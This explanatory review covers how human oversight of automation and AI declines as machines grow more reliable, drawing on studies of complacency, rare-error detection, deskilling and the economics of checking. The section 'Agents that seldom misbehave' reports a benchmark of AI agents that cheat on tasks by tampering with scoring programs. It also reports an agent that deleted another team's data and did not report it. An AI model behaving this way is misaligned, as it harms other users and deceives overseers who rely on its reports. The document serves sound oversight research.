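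An earlier experiment with a version of the same life-support simulation suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the more automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and recovered better when it failed. Manzey and colleagues suspect this is partly because the veto period delayed the repair for a fixed time, so people gained nothing by hurrying. In their own experiment, confirming sooner meant a sooner repair, and students with the third aid spent less time checking than those with the first. The form of the approval step may therefore affect checking as much as the degree of automation does.

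Keeping a person in charge of the last step can also improve their performance on other tasks. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer released the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves. This difference came from handing over the action itself, which is well past the boundary that the meta-analysis proposes.

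### Expert crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of these participants were students who had learned the task a few hours earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone else. Only one of those four, Metzger and Parasuraman's (2005) experiment with air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no relation with the degree of automation.

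Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures using a computer system with one manual setting and three increasingly automated ones. In each scenario they spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure-relief valves, one of which stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crew had to close a second valve to block the leak. The stuck valve caused trouble twice more, during a disturbance elsewhere in the plant and after the reactor shut down automatically.

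More automation did not make the crews slower or less effective at handling the failure, and it did not change their workload. Their situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. However, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, includes ratings from this experiment in which the operators reported worse cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying on top of the procedure as automation increased.

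The slides also cover two related experiments. Participants in one were mostly engineers working alone. Automated procedures made their routine work more efficient but had no effect on how they handled failures. In the other, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help. The researchers searched the records for moments when the operators had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

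Wickens and colleagues raise five objections to the 2020 study. The most important is that the wrong thing failed. A valve in the plant stuck, but the procedure system neither broke down nor gave wrong advice, and a system that helps people manage faults might well help more when it does more. They also object that

- the measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings had been important, and a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open;
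- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which did fit the lumberjack effect;
- eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference;
- the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the objection about sample size by re-analyzing the results with data from two further scenarios in the same series of experiments. This raised the statistical power to 0.94, and they again found no effect of automation on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). A large undetected effect on these crews is therefore unlikely. The re-analysis doesn't address the first objection, because the larger sample still consists of stuck valves and includes no errors by the procedure system.

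By 2024, that objection had become a dispute between the two sides about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined the term too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others. Most experiments simulate a sudden, unexplained loss of the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson would also count what they call systemic failures, in which the automation works as designed but something around it goes wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, faulty sensor data triggered an automated function that the pilots could not overcome. They would also include breakdowns in the interaction between people and machines, such as a mode that the operator doesn't know is active.

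The broader definition suits AI systems. If the customer database contains corrupted addresses, the engineer's AI may apply its merging rule perfectly and still combine the wrong people's records. Her problem resembles the crews' stuck valve more than a tool that has gone offline. But an AI can also choose a bad rule when its data are perfect, and the experiments in which an aid gave wrong advice are a closer match for that kind of error. Few experiments test systemic failures. Kanaan and Donmez, who reviewed studies of automated driving for the same exchange, found only two.

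Fifteen commentaries followed the 2024 article, and several returned to the nuclear study. Endsley again criticised its measure of situation awareness, and also its sample size and its control for the order in which crews met the settings. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order, and that no measure of situation awareness has been properly validated for this kind of work. Another commentator recommended Bayesian statistics, which can assess the evidence that there is no effect, rather than just failing to find one.

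Each crew also met a stuck valve in every scenario. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and then get better at catching later ones, so the crews may have been more alert than they would be after years without a fault. Skraaning and Jamieson report, however, that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews never found it, and the triggering events differed enough between scenarios to delay even crews that had solved the problem before.

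## Do people miss more errors as machines become more reliable?

The nuclear crews had good reason to expect trouble, but people who supervise a reliable machine for months have less and less reason to expect it. Suppose the engineer's AI used to get one merge in ten wrong and now gets one in a hundred wrong. She may trust the tool more and watch it less. She may watch just as closely but dismiss faint signs of an error because errors are now so rare. Or she may have lost the skill to recognise a bad merge. In each case she would miss a larger share of the remaining errors, but her oversight would decline in a different pattern over time.

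### Complacency and consistent machines

*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that it makes people miss failures, based on tests of 40 people using a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a similar experiment with 24 people.

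Participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel in two tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four meters. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the meters drifted off centre. Usually the computer lit a red warning and fixed the fault. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. After that the fault corrected itself, so people who missed it got no sign that they had.

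One group worked with a computer whose reliability stayed constant, catching 14 of every 16 faults for some people and 9 of 16 for others. For a second group, the computer alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups had been equally good at spotting faults by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes with the computer. The gap then widened over two hours of work. People with the alternating computer were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the consistent one caught about a third.

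The machine's reliability made no significant difference. People did about as badly with a computer that consistently missed seven faults in 16 as with one that consistently missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of consistency from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature commitment, in which people form a view of something when they first meet it and then stop revising it. This idea implies that people should lose most of their alertness early, however reliable the machine is. The data only partly fit that prediction, because the gap kept growing after the first half-hour. The averages also can't show whether each person's alertness fell gradually or suddenly.

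The experiment had 24 people spread over four conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. It also didn't test a computer that was right 99% of the time. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested systems closer to that level and found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose.

For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the computer caught no faults. People who had worked with the consistent computer improved, but they still did worse than those who had worked with the alternating one. This suggests that the loss does not fully reverse as soon as delegation ends, although 20 minutes is too short to show that it lasts.

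Complacency also depends on what else people have to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the meters was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. The instructions in the 1992 version told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so some of their neglect of the meters may have been a reasonable way to divide their attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research and also concluded that attention plays a central role. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. An engineer who reads proposed merges in between other tasks is therefore at more risk than one who only reads merges. The latter may lose much of her alertness on the day she takes on a second task, even if the AI has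 not changed.

Making people pay attention prevents only some missed errors. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable self-driving system. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly what the system could not do. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

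The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. Checking everything did not prevent the failure, just as it did not for the Berlin students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The experiments can't show whether oversight declines gradually or suddenly, because each driver met only one obstacle, after the same length of drive.

### A break-even point is not a collapse

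*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled 20 studies of alarms and similar aids to measure how much each aid helped or harmed performance compared with working alone. Below a reliability of about 70%, a figure that is easy to mistake for a threshold, having the aid was worse than having none.

This figure is the reliability at which a person does equally well with or without the aid, and performance need not change abruptly there. Suppose a person working alone gets 80% of cases right. With an aid that is 60% reliable she gets 75%, at 70% she gets 80%, and at 80% she gets 85%. Her accuracy rises by the same five points on either side of 70%. The break-even point is useful to a manager deciding whether to buy the aid, but it doesn't show whether people's oversight declines gradually or suddenly.

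According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but below a reliability of roughly 75% they may still depend on it even when they would do better to ignore it. When an aid is more reliable than they are, people do better with it than alone, but not as well as if they had always followed it. Both results concern the joint performance of person and machine, which can improve while the person catches a smaller share of the machine's errors.

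### Rare errors are harder to call

Even a fully attentive reviewer should catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains why. Suppose the engineer finds each proposed merge more or less suspicious. Wrong merges tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but a wrong merge of a father's and son's records can look fine, and a correct merge can look suspicious because the person has moved house.

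The theory separates two things that affect how many errors she catches. Her *sensitivity*, *d′*, is how much more suspicious wrong merges seem to her than correct ones on average, measured in standard deviations. Her *criterion*, *c*, is the level of suspicion at which she calls a merge wrong. If she raises her criterion, she gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors, even though her sensitivity hasn't changed.

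In the standard version, suspicion follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 for correct merges and *d′* for wrong ones, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Let *p* be the share of merges that are wrong. If a missed error and a false alarm cost the same, the engineer makes the fewest mistakes by flagging a merge whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. That puts her criterion at

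*c* = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*

and she catches a share Φ(*d′* − *c*) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second term is zero when half the merges are wrong and grows as errors become rarer. With a sensitivity of 2, an ideal reviewer of 1,000 merges would get these results:

| Merges that are wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
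|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 421 | 79 | 79 |
| 10% | 46% | 46 | 54 | 16 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 | 9 | fewer than 1 |

As the AI improves, the ideal reviewer misses a much larger share of the errors but far fewer errors in total. Oversight capacity falls from 84% to 10%, while the number of customers whose records go wrong falls from 79 to nine. A company that worries about total harm should still prefer the better AI, but it should worry about the 10% if it counts on its reviewer to stop a particular disaster.

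The result depends heavily on the assumption that a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed error is 99 times as bad, the ideal reviewer catches 84% of errors even when only one merge in 100 is wrong, but she also raises about 157 false alarms for every eight errors she catches. Few people would keep that up for long, and their managers might not want them to.

In the formula, the ideal reviewer's catch rate falls continuously as the AI improves, but it falls faster when the AI is already highly reliable. As the AI goes from 50% to 90% correct, the catch rate falls by 38 points, or about one point for each point of improvement. From 90% to 99%, it falls by 36 points, or four for each point, so early results are a poor guide to later ones.

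### How closely people follow the ideal

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task that resembles screening luggage. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

The searchers shifted their criterion towards the ideal as tools became rarer, but stopped well short of it. As a rough comparison, suppose their criterion was ideal when half the pictures contained a tool. Their 93% catch rate then implies a sensitivity of about 2.95. With that sensitivity, an ideal searcher would have caught 77% of the tools when one picture in ten contained one, and 47% when one in 100 did. The real searchers caught 84% and 70%, so their criterion had moved only about 60% as far as the ideal one. That is fortunate if missing a tool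 is worse than a false alarm.

Wolfe and colleagues later ran experiments with simulated baggage, reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). They found that making targets rare changed searchers' criterion for reporting a target but not their sensitivity. Several attempts to move the criterion back failed, but brief retraining worked when targets were common and searchers learned after each picture whether they had been right. The improvement lasted for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. A company could similarly give reviewers short batches with many planted errors and then show them the answers.

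Some misses may happen because a person who has pressed "no" 50 times in a row presses it again before noticing the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that searchers rarely missed rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder searches, such as baggage, and found that people still frequently missed some types of rare targets even when they could correct their answers. An undo button should therefore help with obvious errors that a reviewer approves out of habit, but much less with errors that are hard to find.

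The best evidence on whether the decline is gradual or sudden comes from Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. They slowly varied how often targets appeared across 1,000 pictures, in a wave between very common and very rare. The searchers' criterion for reporting a target followed the wave, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, stayed the same. This suggests a continuous decline that reverses when errors become common again. When targets were rare, the searchers also gave up sooner on pictures without one, so rarity reduces how much of each picture people check as well as the share of targets they detect. For both reasons, experiments with densely planted errors probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch at work.

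### Agents that seldom misbehave

Some AI agents now make errors rarely enough for this to matter. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. It covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

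The table combines some of the published rates with the signal detection formula, again with a sensitivity of 2 and with misses and false alarms weighted equally. The last two columns are calculated for an ideal reviewer, and nobody has measured them in people.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Share an ideal reviewer catches | Cheating runs missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 7 |
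| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 28% | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 41% | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 54% | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 85% | 79 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 90% | 65 |

A person who reviews ten runs a day by GPT-6.2 Astra would review one that involves cheating about every 12 or 13 working days. If she caught 8% of these, she would find one roughly every 158 working days, or seven months. She would have very few examples to learn from and could easily conclude that the agent never cheats.

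An upgrade can also make a gradual decline look sudden. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5. If a company replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, its ideal reviewer would go straight from catching 54% of cheating runs to catching 28%, though she would miss fewer than half as many. Real reviewers would need time to notice the change, so their decline would probably lag behind the upgrade.

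The cheating rates are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which corresponds to an ideal catch rate between 11% and 41%. Agents may also cheat more or less often on a company's own tasks than in the test scenarios. Sensitivity may differ between models too. Reviewers will do worse than the table suggests if the agents that cheat least also hide it best, and better if the remaining cheating is crude.

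### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who stops doing a job herself may also become less able to tell good work from bad. This loss probably builds up gradually, because forgetting takes time, and lasts until she has practised again. But few people have reason to test what they can do without the AI while it is working, so they might discover two years of slow decline all at once when it fails.

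The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

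*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* explains that higher detection rates reduce later cancers and deaths, so a fall of this size could lead to more of both. But the researchers did not assign doctors or periods at random, and changes in the patients or the season could account for some of the difference. The study also measured how well doctors work without the AI, which is closer to return-to-manual performance than to oversight. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone may or may not be worse at noticing one that the AI has missed.

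The study also cannot show whether there was a threshold, because it compares only two periods. Breaking the results down by doctor would not help much, because each doctor did about 34 unassisted colonoscopies after the AI arrived and found adenomas in about eight of them, far too few to show when a change happened.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized trial on a related problem, whether people acquire a skill in the first place. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete programming tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly sooner.

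The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI's code. This finding is more worrying for oversight because it suggests that people who learn a tool by delegating to an AI may be least prepared to check the AI's work. Still, the quiz followed a single short session, so although the engineers learned less, the result can't show whether experienced engineers forget what they already know.

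The trial can't locate a threshold either, because it only compared engineers who had access to the assistant with engineers who didn't. Recordings of the engineers' screens offer a hint about the shape of the decline. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that engineers who engaged with the material tended to learn it, while those who delegated the work tended not to. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who delegated may have been less interested or less able to begin with.

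*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises other trials with conflicting results. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 people an AI assistant and found that access raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. People who had asked it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate results but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

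The pattern resembles the one in the Berlin life-support experiment, where students kept improving at the work they still did by hand. It suggests that skill may depend less on how much help people get than on whether they still have to work out the answer. In that case the engineer could accept many suggestions with little loss of skill, and start to lose more when she moved to drafting. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive explanations, hints or finished work, vary how much of each they received, and test them repeatedly without the AI. Short breaks from a task seem to do little harm. When Parasuraman and colleagues had a computer take over one flight task for ten minutes at a time, four times in a session, they found no lasting decline in performance when people took it back.

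## When does a reviewer stop checking because it no longer pays?

Most people in these experiments missed errors they were trying to find. A reviewer can also stop looking because she judges, perhaps correctly, that checking isn't worth the effort. Oversight can then fall suddenly even if her skill and alertness never change.

### How a better AI can let more errors through

Suppose it costs the engineer's company $6 of her time to check a merge. When she checks a wrong merge she spots the error 60% of the time, and each error she misses costs $500. Checking pays if

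error rate × chance of finding the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

With these figures, a check breaks even at an error rate of 2% (6 ÷ (0.6 × 500) = 0.02). If the AI gets 2.1% of merges wrong, a check saves $6.30 on average, slightly more than its $6 cost, so it is worth making. If the AI improves to 1.9%, a check saves only $5.70, so the engineer stops checking.

Once she stops checking, escaped errors rise from 0.84% of merges (2.1% × 0.4) to 1.9%, because every wrong merge now gets through. In a batch of 4,000 merges, that is an increase from about 34 escaped errors to 76. The AI's error rate would have to fall to 0.84% for as few errors to escape as when she was checking.

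The company still saves money by stopping. At an error rate of exactly 2%, the combined cost of checks and escaped errors is $10 a merge, the same as the cost of escaped errors without checks. A manager who watches only the total cost would see nothing unusual at the threshold, even though the number of customers who receive someone else's bills more than doubles.

### When the jump becomes a slope

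In the model, the engineer either checks a merge fully or doesn't check it at all. If she can also make a quicker, less thorough check, she can cut back gradually. Suppose she finds the most obvious errors first, so each further dollar of her time reveals fewer, and that spending *t* dollars per merge catches a share 1 − e^(−*t*/*k*) of the errors, with *k* set at 6.55 so that $6 still catches 60%. With an error rate *p* and a loss *L*, she does best to keep checking until another dollar of her time saves only a dollar of losses. She then catches a share 1 − *k*/(*pL*) of the errors, which falls smoothly to zero as the error rate falls to 1.31%.

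Variation in stakes can also make the drop in checking gradual. Suppose the loss from a wrong merge is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the engineer can see how much is at stake before she opens the records. She makes the full $6 check only when the possible loss is above a cut-off, which she raises as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | Errors caught, full check or none | Errors caught, adjustable check | Errors caught, varied stakes |
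|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 74% | 48% |
| 3% | 60% | 56% | 40% |
| 2.1% | 60% | 38% | 31% |
| 1.9% | 0% | 31% | 28% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the reviewer can adjust how much she checks, about 13 errors per 1,000 merges escape at every AI error rate above 1.31%, because she checks just enough less to cancel out the AI's improvement. When the stakes vary between merges, fewer errors escape as the AI improves, and those that escape unchecked are the less harmful ones.

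A small starting cost brings back the jump. If the engineer has to spend $1 of her time opening the records before she can check anything, a very short check is no longer worthwhile. Her detection rate falls gradually to about 40%, then drops to zero when the error rate reaches about 2.2%. The shape of the decline therefore depends heavily on whether the first few seconds of checking are useful on their own. They probably are for a list of names and addresses, but less so for a long script that makes no sense until she has read most of it.

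A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate still stops abruptly once her estimate falls below 2%, but the timing is erratic. She would need to know the outcome of roughly 20,000 merges before the difference between 1.9% and 2.1% was twice the standard error of her estimate, so a lucky month could persuade her to stop too early. Once she stops, she sees few new errors that might change her mind. Different reviewers would stop at different points, so a team's average level of checking would change more smoothly than any one person's.

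*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a paper on recruiters who work with AI, proves that underestimating the AI can improve decisions, because people who distrust it check more. The proof assumes that a person who makes the effort is always right. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also models how workers' misjudgements of an AI affect their effort, and therefore whether a better AI improves their combined results.

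### From doing the job to not looking at all

The engineer can also do the merge by hand. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses both how much to delegate and how carefully to check. The worker weighs the reward for success and the penalty for failure against the effort of doing the job, checking the AI and redoing any work found to be wrong. The best choice is always either manual work, delegation with checks or delegation without them.

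When a worker moves from checked to unchecked delegation, checking falls to zero without a jump, as it does with the adjustable check above. But a worker who is bad at checking can switch straight from manual work to unchecked delegation. In the paper's main example, workers get 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker, so delegating without checking loses 1.4 units on average (14 × 0.10). The worker does the task by hand if that takes 1.39 units of effort, but delegates everything unchecked if it takes 1.41, and the success rate drops at once from 75% to 65%.

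This jump occurs because Huang and colleagues assume that each additional bit of delegation brings the same benefit, so it is best to delegate everything or nothing. When they add a burden that rises faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of the work and the transition becomes smooth. They also relax their assumptions about how the burden and success of checking change with effort, and find that checking may then change less smoothly.

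The jumps are mathematical results that nobody has observed in this form. Huang and colleagues apply the model to a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases, but they present this as an illustration, not a test. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors, but this estimate rests on a difference of one case, since the clinician got 15 cases right with help and the AI got 14 right alone.

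### Paying people to stay vigilant

A company might try to keep the engineer checking by paying her for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that keeping a person vigilant costs more as the AI's errors become rarer. They call this the "human-AI contracting paradox".

To see why, suppose the company pays her a reward for every merge that turns out to be correct, and checking takes effort she values at $6. Checking raises her chance of earning the reward only if the AI is wrong and she notices, which has a probability of 0.6 × *p*. For checking to be worth the effort, the reward must be at least $6 ÷ (0.6 × *p*), or $10/*p*. That is $500 a merge at an error rate of 2%, $1,000 at 1% and $10,000 at 0.1%. At 1%, she would earn an average of $990 a merge without checking and $996 with checking, so she would be paid almost entirely for the AI's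 accuracy.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the worker is indifferent to risk, sustaining any given level of effort requires average pay of at least a constant divided by *p*. More complicated rules may slow the increase as *p* falls, but under any rule based only on accuracy, the minimum pay, measured by how much the worker values it, still grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*.

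The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. At an error rate of 1%, a $1,000 fine for each escaped error would give the engineer the same incentive as the $1,000 reward. If she checked, the fines would cost her only $4 a merge on average, and the company could add that to her wages. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be $10,000, and few people would accept a job in which missing one error could cost them that much.

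The paradox concerns the cost of maintaining effort, and it doesn't imply that effort collapses suddenly. In Yin and colleagues' worked example, the first bit of effort is almost no burden to the worker, and each further bit is a greater burden than the last. With a fixed reward per correct answer, the worker's effort is proportional to the error rate, so it halves when the error rate halves and never quite reaches zero.

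Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying the worker a bonus for each one corrected. If the company plants an error in 5% of the merges, a $200 bonus makes checking worthwhile for the engineer (0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6). The bonuses cost the company an average of $6 a merge, however accurate the AI becomes. The engineer must not be able to recognise planted errors without checking, so the researchers suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. They tested the scheme on survey and protein data, with simulated workers who respond to pay exactly as in the theory.

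In its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative writes that a company facing the paradox may rationally delay adopting advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the engineer's AI gets 40 of 4,000 merges wrong, an error rate of 1%. If the errors could be anywhere, checking doesn't pay. If they are all among 400 merges she can identify in advance, the error rate in that group is 10%, and she can catch 24 of the 40 errors for $2,400.

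Better AI can also raise pay without improving oversight. In a model of investment work, *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds that better AI makes projects more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay more to make effort worthwhile.

### When there is too much to check

In these models, checking stops because errors become rare. It can also stop while errors are common, because the work arrives too fast or takes too long to check.

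You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, consider scientific papers that arrive faster than reviewers can verify them. As in Naito's model, the share checked, *q*, is then capacity divided by workload. The authors of the papers respond by shifting effort from sound research to polish that impresses a hurried reviewer. An author who puts a share *e* of their effort into sound research receives

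*f*(*e*) + (1 − *q*)γ(1 − *e*)

where *f* is the return on sound research and γ is the return on polish when nobody checks. Sound research stops altogether once (1 − *q*)γ ≥ *f*′(0), meaning that polish pays at least as well as the very first bit of sound research.

In most versions of the model by You and colleagues, authors' effort on sound research falls gradually to zero as submissions increase, though the paper calls this a collapse. Suppose reviewers can verify 100 papers, *f*(*e*) is 2*e* − *e*² and γ is 4. With 100 submissions, authors put all their effort into sound research. With 133 submissions they put in half, and with 200 none. Effort drops suddenly only if sound research has constant returns, because authors then switch completely to polish as soon as it brings a higher return.

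The paper warns that a journal or conference can look healthy after sound research has stopped. If errors in superficial judgements vary half as much as the true quality of the papers, scores still correlate at 0.94 with true quality when reviewers verify half of the submissions. The warning is plausible, but the formula for the correlation leaves out the authors' effort, so it doesn't reflect any fall in quality when they stop trying. The model is entirely theoretical and concerns the people whose work is checked. For the engineer's company, it suggests that less checking could make colleagues careless about the AI-written work they submit.

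Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They assume that cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while verifying it takes human time, which limits how far the cost of verification can fall. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are in what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where companies gain by using AI without checking its work.

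For any one task, this boundary can work like the engineer's threshold. If her AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check is worth making as long as it costs less than $15 (0.05 × 0.6 × $500). If an agent took on longer tasks, a check might cost $20. She would then stop checking unless the potential loss had grown too, even though one result in 20 would still be wrong. Across an economy with many kinds of task, the share that people can afford to verify could still shrink gradually, because tasks would cross the boundary at different times.

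Catalini and colleagues also point out that outsiders may bear much of the harm. If the engineer's company bears only $200 of each $500 loss and its customers bear the rest, it stops checking once the error rate falls below 5%, instead of 2%. Between those two rates, checks would save more than they cost overall, but the company has no financial reason to make them. Liability rules that make it pay the full loss would move the threshold back to 2%. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to verify AI as a cheap substitute, since the two may share blind spots. These conclusions, and the paper's claim that the gap between automation and verification is widening, depend on assumptions about costs.

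### Do people respond to costs and rewards?

Experiments support the idea that people check more when checking is easier or more rewarding. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The researchers measured how often people accepted the AI's wrong suggestions.

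When the AI suggested an exit without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's route was highlighted, because they could see where it passed through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

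In another of the studies, 114 people earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze paid 50 cents. At the usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, someone who cared only about money would have spent up to half a minute checking a maze for 50 cents, but less than a second for one cent. Highlighting the route had a larger effect than paying 50 times as much (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the statistical model). Making errors easier to see may therefore work better for a company than paying a bonus, although real AI systems rarely give explanations that expose their errors so clearly.

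Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort and reward of checking but deliberately kept the AI's accuracy about the same, whereas Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, varied the accuracy. In his model, a recruiter reads an application carefully only if she is still unsure enough about the candidate after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose the effort of careful reading counts for a tenth as much as a correct decision. She then reads carefully when, given the AI's advice, the candidate has between a 10% and a 90% chance of being qualified. She either reads an application carefully or doesn't, but the share she reads carefully can fall gradually as the AI improves and leaves fewer candidates in doubt.

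He tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was about 75%, about 85% or 100% accurate, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, which were practice, but not on the other 32. They received their normal hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

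Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent more time on each application, looked at more of its contents and followed the advice less often than those whose AI was 85% accurate. They also made better decisions, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, not for the share of correct decisions. Their AI made about ten more errors per 100 applications, so they had to correct more errors, net of any good advice they rejected, just to match the other group's share of correct decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit.

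Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those without AI, contrary to the model's prediction that people who get no useful advice make the most effort. Perhaps comparing one's own judgement with the AI's takes time, or unreliable advice makes people more careful.

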